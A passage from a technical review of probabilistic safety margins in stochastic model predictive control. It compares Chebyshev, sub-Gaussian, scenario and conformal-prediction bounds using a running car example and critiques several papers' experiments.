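An error that is exactly zero 99% of the time and otherwise 1.15 m to one side or the other reaches Chebyshev's limit. The car's error builds up from many independent pushes, so it can't have exactly this distribution, but it can come close. Suppose the road is smooth except that about once in 940 steps a shove moves the car 1.53 m to the left or right. The standard deviation of the disturbance is still 0.05 m. After each shove the steering needs five steps to bring the error below 1 m, so the car is off the road about 0.5% of the time. With Gaussian disturbances of the same variance, it would practically never leave the road. No valid bound that uses only the variance can therefore be below 0.5% at 1 m, and Chebyshev's bound of 1.3% is less than three times that.

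The single-peak assumption rules out such isolated lumps far from the centre, because a single-peaked distribution with probability in the tail must also have probability between the peak and the tail. The worst case combines a spike at zero with a flat slab that extends to one and a half times the margin, so only a third of the slab lies outside. This condition is looser than the one for resets, since the peak need not be at the mean and the distribution need not be symmetric. But it applies to the accumulated error rather than to each push. Sums of symmetric single-peaked disturbances have a single peak, but sums of asymmetric ones may not. For the gusty wind described earlier, the accumulated error does have a single peak, because the logarithm of the wind's density is concave and adding independent disturbances preserves that property.

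Real heavy tails usually fall between the extremes. In a numerical calculation of the long-run error for the Student's t disturbance with three degrees of freedom, the error exceeds the Gaussian 2% margin 2.4% of the time, the 1% margin 1.6% of the time, and the 0.1% margin 0.6% of the time, which is six times the intended risk. A true risk of 0.1% requires a margin of 0.62 m. The single-peak bound is safe but almost four times as wide as necessary. The Gaussian margins are less accurate at low risk levels because many small disturbances average out towards a Gaussian in the middle of the distribution, while single large disturbances cause most of the errors far from the centre.

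None of the variance-based bounds applies if the variance is infinite. This is easy to miss because a recorded sample always has a finite variance, which an engineer can put into Chebyshev's formula. The safety layer's theorem still holds if the engineer can compute a band some other way. If the distribution is known exactly, the band can be computed from it, as in the Cauchy example, where the 98% band was ±0.95 m. A lower moment can also give a band. If the average size of a push is 1 cm, the average size of the error is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 m, and Markov's inequality gives a 2% margin of 5 m, which is valid but too wide to be useful on a road.

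### Six states instead of one

The margins grow further when a band has to cover several state variables at once. Hewing and Zeilinger use an ellipsoid shaped by the long-run covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the error:

$$R = \{e : e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e \le r^2\}.$$

The quantity $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$ is the error's squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. With $n$ state variables its average is $n$, so by Markov's inequality the error falls outside the ellipsoid $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e \le r^2$ with probability at most $n/r^2$. For six state variables, guaranteeing 98% coverage with this bound requires $r = \sqrt{300}$, or about 17.3 standard deviations in every direction. If the error is Gaussian, the chi-squared distribution gives $r \approx 3.9$.

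An ellipsoid makes the margin wider than necessary if the machine has only a few limits. In the running example, it covers errors in speed and in position along the road, although only the sideways error can take the car over the edge. Hewing and Zeilinger therefore recommend aligning the band with the constraint. A band that limits only the sideways error can be computed from the variance in that direction. This reduces Chebyshev's $\lambda$ from 17.3 to 7.1 and the margin from 1.99 m to 0.81 m.

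The reduction in margin depends on how many limits share the risk. Suppose all six states have limits on both sides and the total risk is still 2%. Each state then gets a third of a percent, for which Chebyshev's inequality again requires $\sqrt{300}$ standard deviations, the same as for the ellipsoid. For Gaussian errors, dividing the risk this way still reduces the margin from 3.9 to 2.9 standard deviations, because thin-tailed errors need only a slightly wider margin when the allowed risk is smaller.

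### Two peaks are not a heavy tail

The rutted road, with its pushes of 0.05 m to either side, doesn't meet the conditions for resets. Yet its disturbance is sub-Gaussian with the smallest possible proxy, since

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(sw)] = \cosh(0.05s) \le \exp(0.05^2 s^2/2).$$

Its variance proxy equals its variance, so the second row of the table applies directly. Any bounded disturbance is sub-Gaussian, whatever its shape, although the proxy may be much larger than the variance. If an engineer knows only that the gusty wind's pushes span 0.21 m, they can use the general rule for bounded variables (Hoeffding's lemma) to set $\tau$ to half that range, or about 0.106 m. The 2% margin is then 0.74 m, wider than the 0.54 m from the single-peak inequality.

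A Student's t disturbance is not sub-Gaussian. Its density falls only as a power of the distance while $\exp(sw)$ grows exponentially, so the expected value in the definition is infinite for every nonzero $s$. Laplace noise is not sub-Gaussian either. Its tails fall exponentially, but the expected value is still infinite once $s$ is large enough.

Multimodal and heavy-tailed errors need different remedies. For small separate peaks, a sub-Gaussian band without resets is enough. For peaks that are far apart, such a band is valid but so wide that it is nearly useless. If an oncoming car will be 4 m to one side or the other of the average forecast, $\tau$ is 4 m and the 2% margin is 12 m, although the car can't be more than 4 m from the average. The planner then needs to treat each possibility separately. With a heavy tail, separating possibilities doesn't help, and the engineer has to widen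 the band, accept a higher stated risk or find evidence that errors can't exceed some limit.

### Planning with only the variance

Yan, Goulart and Cannon, in *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, build a planner that needs only the mean and covariance of independent disturbances. They add up the violation probabilities over an unlimited future, giving later steps less weight:

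$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(\|Cx(k)\| \ge 1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Here $C$ scales the state so that the limit is 1. Chebyshev's inequality replaces each probability with the mean of $\|Cx(k)\|^2$, which is the squared planned value plus a variance. This simplifies the planning problem, but it measures the error from the centre of the road instead of from the planned line. For a line 0.30 m off centre in the running example, the bound is 0.09 + 0.013, or about 10%. Measuring from the line, with 0.70 m of clearance to the nearer edge, would give 2.7%.

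Like Wang and Gros, Yan and colleagues let the guarantee change during the run. After each disturbance, the planner recalculates the discounted sum the old plan would now need and uses it as the limit for the new plan.

The discount makes this a weak guarantee about the distant future. In their simulation, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the limit is 1.5, while the weights of all the steps add up to 10. A controller that broke no constraint for 19 steps and then broke it at every later step would have a sum of 1.35 and still meet the limit. The designer of a safety layer for a car would have to choose the discount carefully, or restart the count often enough that no stretch of driving has negligible weight.

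The simulated system was a pair of connected tanks with Laplace noise. Over 10,000 runs with a fixed feedback gain, the discounted sum was 0.448, less than a third of the limit. The firm feedback kept violations rare, but the average cost was 639.9. Yan and colleagues also let the planner choose its gain from a precomputed list, starting with a firm one and moving to lower-cost ones as room became available. The sum rose to 0.914, still well below the limit, and the average cost fell to 8.4. Chebyshev's inequality is one reason so much of the allowance remained unused. The results also show that an engineer can recover some of the lost performance without assuming anything more about the noise.

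### Planning for sub-Gaussian noise

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (Ao, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) slows the growth of the safety margin by assuming thin tails. It extends the planner by Muntwiler and colleagues, which combines indirect feedback with state estimation, from Gaussian to sub-Gaussian noise. Because the nominal state never resets, the proof doesn't require a symmetric or single-peaked distribution.

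Their main tool is a matrix version of the variance proxy. A random vector $X$ with mean zero has the proxy $\Sigma$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(h^\top X)] \le \exp(h^\top \Sigma h / 2) \quad \text{for every vector } h.$$

A single number would have to cover the most uncertain direction, so it would exaggerate the uncertainty in all the others. The matrix also follows the same rules as a covariance matrix. If $X$ has the proxy $\Sigma$, then $AX$ has the proxy $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the proxies of successive disturbances add up. An engineer can therefore compute the band with the same recursion as for Gaussian noise. For a single limit, the margin is $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ proxy standard deviations in any number of dimensions, where $\delta$ is the permitted risk. For an ellipsoid around six states at 98%, the proxy-based formula gives a radius of 4.6, compared with 3.9 for Gaussian errors and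 17.3 from Chebyshev's inequality.

The proxies add up even if the disturbances are neither independent nor identically distributed, provided that, whatever has happened so far, the next disturbance has mean zero and satisfies the same proxy bound. This covers a case that the 2019 safety layer excludes, in which a policy meets rougher bumps when it drives fast. If the engineer chooses a proxy large enough for the highest speed, the policy's choice of speed cannot invalidate the band.

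The theorem guarantees recursive feasibility and satisfaction of the chance constraints at each step, as the other indirect-feedback schemes do. Ao and colleagues' proof doesn't use the planner's cost either, so the band should also work in a safety layer, although they don't test one.

They compared five kinds of band at a required coverage of 95%, in simulations of a mass on a spring, a landing rocket and a spinal surgery drill. The share of errors inside the band at the worst step was as follows.

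| Band | Mass on a spring | Landing rocket | Surgical drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99% |
| Gaussian | 89.4% | 63.6% | 94% |
| Chebyshev | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Worst case | almost 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From sampled runs | 94.8% | 64.1% | 94% |

Both the Gaussian band and the band from sampled runs failed on the rocket because the noise depended on where the rocket went, so the Gaussian band's failure is not evidence about heavy tails. The noise became seven times larger near the ground. The band from sampled runs assumes no particular error distribution, but it failed just as badly because the test runs used different inputs from the calibration runs.

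Ao and colleagues ran each planner in closed loop 100 times per task, with a 5% limit on the violation rate at each step. On the spring task with Student's t noise, the highest violation rate at any step was 5% for the sub-Gaussian planner, 10% for the Gaussian planner and 0% for the Chebyshev planner. Their average costs were 3.84, 3.10 and 6.34. Ten violations in 100 runs, counted at the worst of many steps, are only moderate evidence that the Gaussian planner's true violation rate exceeds the limit, and it stayed within the limit on the other two tasks. The Chebyshev planner, which protects against every distribution with the same variance, had about twice the Gaussian planner's cost, while the sub-Gaussian planner's cost was about a quarter higher. On the rocket task, the increases were 33% and 4%. A worst-case planner found no feasible plan in any of the three tasks.

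The experiment with Student's t noise doesn't quite test the theorem, however. Ao and colleagues made the noise sub-Gaussian by cutting it off at 5, which is more than 300 times its scale of 0.015 and so has no visible effect in a simulation. Applying the definition to values just below the cut-off shows that the true $\tau$ is above 0.6. Where no formula was available, they estimated proxies from 5,000 samples. Such an estimate can't exceed half the range of the samples, which is typically a half-range below 0.2 for this noise, so the estimate is typically at least three times too small. With a correct proxy, the margin after one step would be about 1.5, in a task where the mass had to approach a target at 0.5 without passing it.

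The planner did well anyway, because at a risk of 5% the extreme tail hardly matters. The experiment is good evidence that a sub-Gaussian formula with an estimated proxy gives a sensible margin for moderately heavy tails at moderate risks. It doesn't show that the guarantee extends to heavy-tailed noise, and at a risk of one in 100,000 the same formula could fail badly.

### A margin for the whole run

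Thin tails are even more valuable when the guarantee must cover a whole run. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) uses them for nonlinear machines. Its method, set erosion, is a form of constraint tightening that shrinks the safe set by a ball whose radius may change from step to step. A noise-free copy of the machine receives the same inputs as the real one and must stay inside the shrunken set. If the real machine stays within that radius of its copy for all $T$ steps with probability $1-\delta$, the whole run is safe with at least that probability.

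The method needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that two copies of the machine with the same input end up at most $L$ times as far apart after one step. When $L$ is below one, the simplest version of their radius is

$$r_t = \sigma_w\sqrt{\frac{1-L^{2t}}{1-L^2}}\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \ln\frac{2T}{\delta}},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance proxy of the disturbance, $n$ is the number of states, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ depend on a parameter that the engineer may tune. The first square root describes how disturbances accumulate and fade. The second contains the risk and the length of the run only inside a logarithm, so long runs and high safety levels cost little.

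In the running example, with the steering's correction built into the machine, $L$ is 0.9. For 60 steps and a total risk of 2%, the radius is 0.53 m, compared with about 0.39 m from the exact calculation for Gaussian noise and 6.3 m from dividing the risk among the steps with Chebyshev's inequality. The margin for a whole run now fits on the road, which it did not when we used the variance alone, but only because the formula assumes thin tails.

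The margin must be wider for a machine whose dynamics don't bring nearby copies closer together. For the cyclist with uncorrected sideways drift, $L$ is 1, and the corresponding formula gives 1.30 m over 60 steps. When $L$ is above 1, the radius grows exponentially with time, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding a stabilising controller first and calculating $L$ for the combination. They also show that the planner's reactions don't change $L$, which earlier work had left unresolved. The machine and its copy receive the same input, and only the difference between their states matters. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds when the policy is learned.

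Liu and colleagues tested the method at a level of 99.9% on a wheeled robot over 30 steps and on a flat model of a quadrotor over 2,000 steps. All 1,000 runs of each were safe. These results are consistent with the guarantee but can't confirm it, because a system that failed in 0.3% of runs would still have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs safely. Both tests used Gaussian noise, so they don't show how loose the margin is for other sub-Gaussian disturbances.

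### When the model comes from data as well

The margins so far assume that the engineer knows the machine's equations. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (Teutsch and Leibold, 2026) drops this assumption for linear systems. Its planner works from one recorded sequence of inputs and outputs, without a record of the disturbances. The disturbances must be independent, identically distributed and sub-Gaussian with a known proxy. The engineer also needs a bounded set of models that contains the true one, and a feedback gain that stabilises every model in the set.

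The margin then has two parts, each with half of the permitted risk. One covers future disturbances and equals $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ times the proxy standard deviation, calculated for the least favourable model in the set. The other covers the error in the estimated model, caused by unknown disturbances that distorted the recording. This part grows with the number of unknown coefficients, so it becomes large for machines with many states.

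Their planner follows the 2018 rule and restarts from the measured state whenever it can. The theorem guarantees that the constraints hold with the required probability, conditional on the most recent measurement from which a restart succeeded. As the lopsided example showed, this guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the run as a whole. Sub-Gaussian noise can be lopsided or have two peaks, so the theorem for symmetric single-peaked noise can't extend the guarantee to the whole run in general. Teutsch and Leibold note that forbidding restarts recovers the indirect-feedback guarantee.

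Teutsch and Leibold simulated each planner in 1,000 runs of 30 steps, with Gaussian noise and a permitted risk of 10%. Compared with a planner that knew the exact model, the data-driven planner had a 2.3% higher control cost on average, and the version without restarts had an 8.5% higher one. The data-driven planner never violated a constraint, although 10% was allowed, so its margin was much wider than necessary. A version that ignored the error in the estimated model had a slightly lower control cost than the exact planner but exceeded the 10% limit at some steps. The necessary margin lies between these two, and for this system even the wider one added little to the control cost. To obtain a bounded set of models, however, Teutsch and Leibold had to cut off the noise at two standard deviations while recording the data, which an engineer with a real machine can't do.

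### Which tail does a learned model have?

The row of the margin table that applies to a learned model depends on the model's actual errors. We can learn little about those errors from these experiments, because the experimenters generated most of the noise themselves. The surgical task of Ao and colleagues comes closest to a realistic case, with an algorithm that estimated a vertebra's position by fitting a bone model to simulated ultrasound images. At the worst step, the Gaussian band contained the error in 94 of 100 runs, which is indistinguishable from the required 95. But the algorithm searched only a bounded region, so its errors couldn't have had a heavy tail in the strict sense.

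An engineer with a record of independent errors can check it for clear signs of a heavy tail. Among 10,000 Gaussian errors, even one beyond five standard deviations would be a surprise, while Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom would produce about 32. Finding such errors rules out a Gaussian distribution, but not finding them proves less, because a shove that comes once in 100,000 steps would be missing from nine out of ten records of this length. If that shove were 16 m long, it alone would account for a standard deviation of 0.05 m.

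## Can recorded errors replace an assumed distribution?

A known variance, a single peak and a thin tail are assumptions about future errors. Past errors can contradict these assumptions but cannot confirm them. Conformal prediction avoids them by setting the safety margin directly from the recorded errors. It assumes only that the next run comes from the same process as the recorded runs.

### Ranking runs instead of modelling them

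Suppose an engineer records 49 runs of 60 steps in the running example and notes the largest distance between the car and its line in each run. The engineer then sets the half-width of the band to the largest of these 49 distances. A fiftieth run leaves the band only if its largest distance exceeds all the others. If all 50 runs come from the same process, each is equally likely to contain the largest distance, so the new run leaves the band with a probability of at most 1/50, or 2%.

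Split conformal prediction generalises this argument:

1. Choose a score that turns a whole error trajectory into one number, such as the largest distance from the line.
2. Compute the score of each of the $M$ recorded runs.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank $\lceil(1-\vartheta)(M+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\vartheta$ is the permitted risk. Call it $\hat q$.
4. The set consists of all trajectories whose score is at most $\hat q$.

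The score $R^{(0)}$ of the next run then satisfies

$$\Pr(R^{(0)} \le \hat q) \ge 1-\vartheta.$$

The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs from one unchanging process meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also at most $1-\vartheta+1/(M+1)$, so it is close to $1-\vartheta$ when the record is long.

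With too few runs, the required rank is $M+1$, which is one more than the number of scores. The method then returns an infinite set. To get a finite set, an engineer needs

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\vartheta} - 1,$$

which is 49 runs for a 2% risk and 999 for 0.1%. For one in 100,000 it is 99,999, so conformal prediction cannot certify very small risks from a modest record.

### The average band and the band in the car

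The 2% is an average over both the next run and the 49 recorded runs. If the errors in those 49 runs happened to be unusually small, the band will be too narrow on every later run.

*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the distribution of the band's coverage across possible records, which is a Beta distribution for independent runs and a continuous score. With 49 runs, the band covers less than a fraction $c$ of future runs only if all 49 recorded scores fell in the lowest fraction $c$ of the score distribution, which happens with probability $c^{49}$. The chance that the band covers less than 98% of future runs is therefore $0.98^{49}$, or 37%, and the chance that it covers less than 95% is 8%.

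If a manufacturer calibrates once and installs the same band in 10,000 cars, there is a 37% chance that every car exceeds the 2% risk. The average guarantee would be accurate only across many manufacturers, each with its own record.

A longer record reduces this variation. With 4,999 runs, the coverage still averages 98%, but its standard deviation is only 0.2 percentage points. An engineer can also require a chosen confidence that the band in the car covers at least 98% of future runs. If the band is again the largest recorded score, 99% confidence requires $0.98^M \le 0.01$, or 228 runs instead of 49. For a 0.1% risk, the same confidence requires 4,603 runs instead of 999.

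### Conformal bands in a planner

Vogel and colleagues add conformal bands to stochastic MPC. Their method starts from recorded disturbance sequences, each as long as the run the planner must cover. The engineer feeds each sequence through the error recursion, starting from zero error, to get one error trajectory per recording. Because the recordings contain disturbances instead of errors, the engineer can change the feedback gain and recompute the trajectories without driving again.

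The score has to combine errors at different times and in different state variables. Vogel and colleagues measure each error in standard deviations and take the largest value over the run:

$$s(E) = \max_{t}\sqrt{(e(t)-\hat\mu_t)^\top\hat\Sigma_t^{-1}(e(t)-\hat\mu_t)}.$$

The mean $\hat\mu_t$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_t$ at each step come from recorded runs that are not used for calibration. Estimates from the calibration runs would fit those runs better than new ones, so the calibration scores would be too low.

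Each step gets an ellipsoid $E_t$, and with probability $1-\vartheta$ the error stays inside the ellipsoid for its step throughout the run. In the running example, a quantile of 3.4 would give a band of ±0.17 m after one step and ±0.39 m once the error has settled. The planner tightens the state limits to $X \ominus E_t$ and the input limits to $U \ominus KE_t$, so the limits are looser at the start of a run, when the ellipsoids are smaller. The terminal set must lie inside the tightened limits of every step, because the shifted plan reaches it one step later each time.

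Because the planner uses indirect feedback, the error in the car's real run comes from the same process as the recorded trajectories, so the ranking argument applies to that run. By the theorem, if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do too, and the state satisfies its limits at every step of the run with probability at least $1-\vartheta$. The same holds for the inputs. As with the earlier schemes, the proof doesn't use the planner's cost function, so these bands should also work in a safety layer, although Vogel and colleagues don't test one.

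Indirect feedback involves no reset, so the proof does not need to compare a centred error with a shifted one. That comparison was the only reason to require a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. The method also allows disturbances within a run to depend on each other, because it ranks whole runs.

Infinite variance doesn't affect the coverage either, because the sample covariance is used only to measure how large each error is. A poor covariance estimate changes the shape and size of the set, but the same measure is applied to the calibration runs and the next run, so their ranks remain comparable. The set may still be so large that no plan can satisfy the tightened limits.

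### Where the record runs out

The guarantee holds only until the run ends. To cover an hour of driving at a 2% risk, an engineer needs at least 49 hour-long recordings. Cutting one long recording into 49 pieces is not equivalent, because neighbouring pieces may share the same wind and road surface. Near the end of a run, the planning horizon extends past the last calibrated step, so Vogel and colleagues suggest calibrating for the extra steps, stopping early or shortening the horizon.

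The disturbances also have to be measurable. With exact sensors and an exact model, an engineer can compute each one as $w(k) = x(k+1)-Ax(k)-Bu(k)$. If the model is slightly wrong, this difference includes the model's error, which can change with how the policy drives. With noisy sensors, the engineer also needs samples of the measurement noise. Vogel and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for that case, but note that obtaining both kinds of sample would require a separate estimation procedure.

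They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, allowing a 10% risk over a 100-step run. They used 250 recorded runs to estimate the covariances and 500 for calibration. The conformal sets were smaller than those from Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound, which give a radius of $\sqrt{2\times120/0.1}$, or about 49 standard deviations, for two state variables and 120 steps (the run plus the horizon). Under Gaussian errors, dividing the risk among the steps in the same way would give 3.8, so most of the excess comes from Chebyshev's inequality. With the same sets, replanning at every step lowered the average cost by 1.9% compared with solving the whole problem once at the start.

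In a second test with noisy sensors, the set contained 92.3% of 1,000 new error trajectories. If the calibration again used 500 runs, the set's coverage would typically differ from 90% by about 1.3 percentage points, so this result is unremarkable. The system stayed within the limits in 99% of runs because the target was well inside them.

The experiment barely tests multimodal errors and does not test heavy-tailed ones. The disturbance is a mixture of two Gaussians whose centres are only 2.001 standard deviations apart. Two equal Gaussians merge into a single peak at a distance of 2 standard deviations, so this mixture has practically one flat top, and its tails are thin. Support for the method under widely separated peaks and heavy tails comes from the proof.

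### What a heavy tail costs

Conformal prediction still needs a wide band when errors are heavy-tailed. If the chance that a score exceeds $r$ falls as $r^{-a}$, the score's quantile at risk $\vartheta$, and therefore the band's width, is proportional to $\vartheta^{-1/a}$. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the width by $10^{1/a}$, which is 3.2 for $a = 2$ and 2.2 for $a = 3$, the tail index of Student's t with three degrees of freedom. For a Gaussian, the factor is only about 1.3, because the two-sided quantile rises from 2.58 to 3.29 standard deviations.

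In the running example with Gaussian disturbances, a long record would give a band close to ±0.39 m for a 2% risk over 60 steps, even if the engineer didn't know the disturbances were Gaussian. Lowering the risk to 0.2% would widen the band, but to less than ±0.48 m. With Student's t disturbances of the same variance, almost every large excursion comes from one large push. A rough calculation on that basis gives ±0.6 m at 2% and ±1.2 m at 0.2%, which is more than the clearance. A better statistical method couldn't shrink this band, because the errors do reach that far.

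Heavy tails also make the band's width depend more on which runs happen to be recorded. Across the middle 90% of possible records of 49 runs, the widest band is 1.7 times the narrowest for Gaussian scores and 7.5 times the narrowest for scores with a tail of index 2. Coverage varies in the same way in both cases, but with the heavy tail, a small difference in coverage can change the width by several metres of road.

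The 16 m shove, an extreme example, comes once in 100,000 steps and so appears in about 0.06% of 60-step runs. A band for a 2% risk can exclude it and still meet that limit, whereas a margin based on the variance has to allow for it. At a risk of 0.1%, the ideal band could still exclude it. But an engineer with the minimum of 999 runs sets the band from the largest recorded score, and there is a 45% chance that at least one of those runs contains the shove. If one does, the layer becomes so cautious that no plan fits on the road. If none does, the layer is usable. At a risk of 0.01%, the band has to include the shove, however much data the engineer collects.

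### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, which engineers used before conformal prediction became common in control, also relies on samples. It draws a set of possible disturbance sequences and looks for the best decision that satisfies the limits in all of them. The slow sampling planner in Köhler and Zeilinger's comparison worked this way.

Its guarantee also comes from counting. In a convex problem with $n$ free numbers, at most $n$ of the samples determine the solution, and the others could disappear without changing it. Add one new sample to $M$ old ones. The old solution can fail on the new sample only if the new sample is among the at most $n$ that determine the solution for all $M+1$. The average risk is therefore at most

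$$\frac{n}{M+1}.$$

When only one number is free, such as the width of a band, the scenario result is the same as the conformal result. Lützow and colleagues show that split conformal prediction is a special case of a scenario problem. For a 2% risk, a plan with 30 free inputs needs at least 1,499 samples, compared with 49 for the band.

The counting argument applies only to convex problems. In a non-convex problem, such as choosing which side of an obstacle to pass, far more than $n$ samples may determine the solution. Methods for non-convex problems count these samples after solving, so an engineer can't know beforehand what risk bound the solution will have.

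Sampling while driving is also expensive, because the planner has to impose its limits separately for every sample at every step. Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015), in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, note that the online effort rises sharply and that nothing guarantees a solution at the next step. They sample offline instead, to compute the tightening of each limit. This normally involves a hard search for the best samples to discard, but the tightening of one limit is a single number, so sorting the samples gives the exact answer. To keep the risk below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, they may discard up to

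$$r \le \varepsilon M - \sqrt{2\varepsilon M\ln(1/\beta)}$$

of the $M$ samples. A second inequality keeps the risk from falling too far below $\varepsilon$. In their simulated voltage converter, they wanted the violation rate to be within a twentieth of the permitted 20%, with a confidence parameter of 0.0001. The two inequalities together then require about 47,000 samples. That is easy with a simulator and unrealistic with a fleet of test cars. Once the tightening was done, each plan took about 4 milliseconds to compute.

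Over 10,000 simulations, Lorenzen and colleagues' planner violated its limit in 20% of the first six steps, exactly the permitted rate, while an earlier method based on a confidence region violated it in only 14.4%. However, the planner relies on disturbances being bounded to stay feasible when it restarts from the measured state, so it gives no guarantee for unbounded heavy tails.

Using a single error set for all limits can waste part of the permitted risk. If the error distribution is lopsided, the shortest interval with 95% coverage may leave the whole remaining 5% on one side. A planner that operates at the limit on that side then violates it 5% of the time, but at the opposite limit it is as cautious as a worst-case planner. Giving each limit its own margin avoids this. An engineer can do the same for a whole run with a conformal score that measures only errors towards the limits that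 matter. Indirect feedback allows such one-sided bands.

Wabersich and Zeilinger have already used the scenario approach for the data-based design of their worst-case safety layer for linear systems.

### One ellipse or three

An ellipsoid poorly describes an error distribution with several separate peaks. Lützow and colleagues tested other shapes on forecasts of a vehicle's position at an intersection. The predictor used half a second of motion to forecast the position up to five seconds ahead. Its errors formed one compact cluster at 0.2 seconds, but three clusters at three and five seconds.

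The target was 95% coverage, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling short because of an unlucky record. Each calibration used 2,000 recorded positions, and the experiment was repeated 500 times. The average areas for the three-second forecast were as follows.

| Use of the 2,000 records | One ellipse | Union of three ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters for the shape, one quarter for the threshold | 7.55 | 3.33 |
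| Half for the shape, half for the threshold | 6.82 | 2.79 |
| All for both | 5.64 | 2.76 |

Using three ellipses halved the area, while the choice of calibration method made much less difference. Lützow and colleagues propose fitting the shape and the threshold together, without splitting the data (last row). The required sample size then grows with the number of free parameters in the shape. One ellipse in the plane has three, so keeping the average risk at 2% takes at least 149 records instead of 49. An ellipsoid for six state variables has 21 and needs at least 1,049.

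For the union of ellipses, the joint fit is no longer convex. Lützow and colleagues used a heuristic that has no coverage guarantee and took 26 to 59 seconds, whereas the split methods took less than 10 milliseconds. The split methods keep their guarantee for any shape because it depends only on ranks. But for the 0.2-second forecast, which had only one cluster to fit, a few bad fits raised the average area of the split unions to 15 and 33 times that of the heuristic. All the methods reached the target coverage in every repetition, and the lowest measured coverage was 95.4%.

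A union of separate ellipses is not convex, which makes it harder to use in a planner. The method of Vogel and colleagues requires a convex score so that the error set is convex. The benefit of using a union would depend on whose errors it describes.

A union would bring no benefit for the car's own errors. Suppose the car always ends up 0.35 to 0.45 m to the left or right of its line. The union is then two short intervals with a gap between them. The planner must keep the car on the road for every error in the set, so it needs a margin of 0.45 m on each side, just as it would if the gap were filled. Tightening any convex limit by a union gives the same result as tightening it by the smallest convex set that contains the union.

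If an oncoming car will be in one of two places 8 m apart, the road between them is free. A single convex set covering both places blocks that road, while a union of separate sets lets the planner pass through. But the planner then has to choose between separate openings, which makes the problem nonconvex. A fast solver may miss the best plan or fail to find one that exists, and the simple scenario bound no longer applies, though the forecast's coverage remains valid.

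### Modes that almost never occur

A set with 98% coverage can still fail completely in a rare mode. If oncoming cars turn left in 1% of the recorded runs, a set that ignores left turns can cover 98% of runs. The guarantee would hold on average over all runs but would not ensure any coverage when a car turned left.

*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) calibrates each mode separately. It presents a monitor, which warns of danger but doesn't plan. The monitor forecasts the margin by which a future trajectory will satisfy a safety requirement, and a negative margin means a violation. A generative model produces possible trajectories from the current state, and a classifier sorts them into modes such as left, right and straight on. For each mode, the monitor takes a range of margins from the generated trajectories and widens or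 narrows it using recorded trajectories of the same mode. The generative model doesn't have to be accurate, because the calibration corrects the range.

At a crossroads where turning right was forbidden, the separate ranges had a combined width of 7.42, compared with 15.37 for one range over all modes. More usefully, they showed that right turns were dangerous and the other two directions were safe. When the requirement was to keep a distance from another car, all three modes were safe, and one had larger margins than the other two. In that case, the separate ranges were 18% wider in total than the single range, which can happen because each mode needs its own 90% coverage.

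Cairoli and colleagues report that every mode met the 90% target, but their table lists three modes with coverage between 86% and 88%. Part of this shortfall could be chance, since there were 200 test states. The guarantee also applies to the modes the classifier assigns. If the classifier confuses a left turn with driving straight, the calibration for left turns uses the wrong trajectories.

In a navigation task with two rarely used routes, some of the ranges were infinitely wide because the minimum sample size now applies to each mode. A mode needs nine records for 90% coverage and 49 for 98%. If the mode occurs in 1% of runs, collecting 49 examples takes about 4,900 runs on average, and certifying it at a 0.1% risk takes about 99,900. The infinite ranges at least show the lack of data, which a single range over all modes would have hidden. An engineer may have to stage a rare and dangerous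 manoeuvre on a test track. The per-mode guarantee still holds if the staged examples resemble real ones, because it doesn't depend on how often the mode occurs.

### A shield around a planner that works from images

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction in a safety layer for a planner that works from camera images alone. The system is built on a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. This world model is a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of its pixels. That description doesn't directly show whether a car will hit a wall, so a second network translates the predictions into vehicle motion, and a third marks the unsafe areas in the current image.

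Each calibration run provides one score, its largest error in position or heading over the whole forecast, relative to the largest such error in the training data. The conformal quantile of 1,000 scores gives a tube with 95% coverage around the predicted path. The shield checks a proposed action sequence step by step and keeps the longest opening part after which the vehicle can still brake to a stop with the whole tube inside the safe area. It checks every sequence the planner tries. It also checks the final plan, because averaging safe sequences can produce an unsafe one.

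Kim and colleagues tested the layer on simulated parking with a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic car park. The success rates were 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0%, and none of the 288 trials ended in a violation. Without the shield, 34.4% of the trailer trials were unsafe. With the shield but without the conformal tube, some violations occurred in the first two settings, and success fell in all three. A tube can matter even when the predicted path is nearly straight, because a small error in the angle between tractor and trailer moves the trailer a long way. The absence of violations is encouraging but limited evidence, because a system with a 1% violation rate would complete 288 trials without one about 6% of the time.

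The formal guarantee covers much less than the experiments. With 95% probability, the vehicle satisfies its constraints at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions if it carries out one returned plan without replanning. This assumes that a valid stopping plan existed at the start, that the network marking unsafe areas never misses one, that obstacles stand still, and that the returned plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs. In the experiments, the planner replanned after every block. One successful trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and adding up a 5% risk for each gives a total above 100%, which is no useful bound on the risk of the whole manoeuvre.

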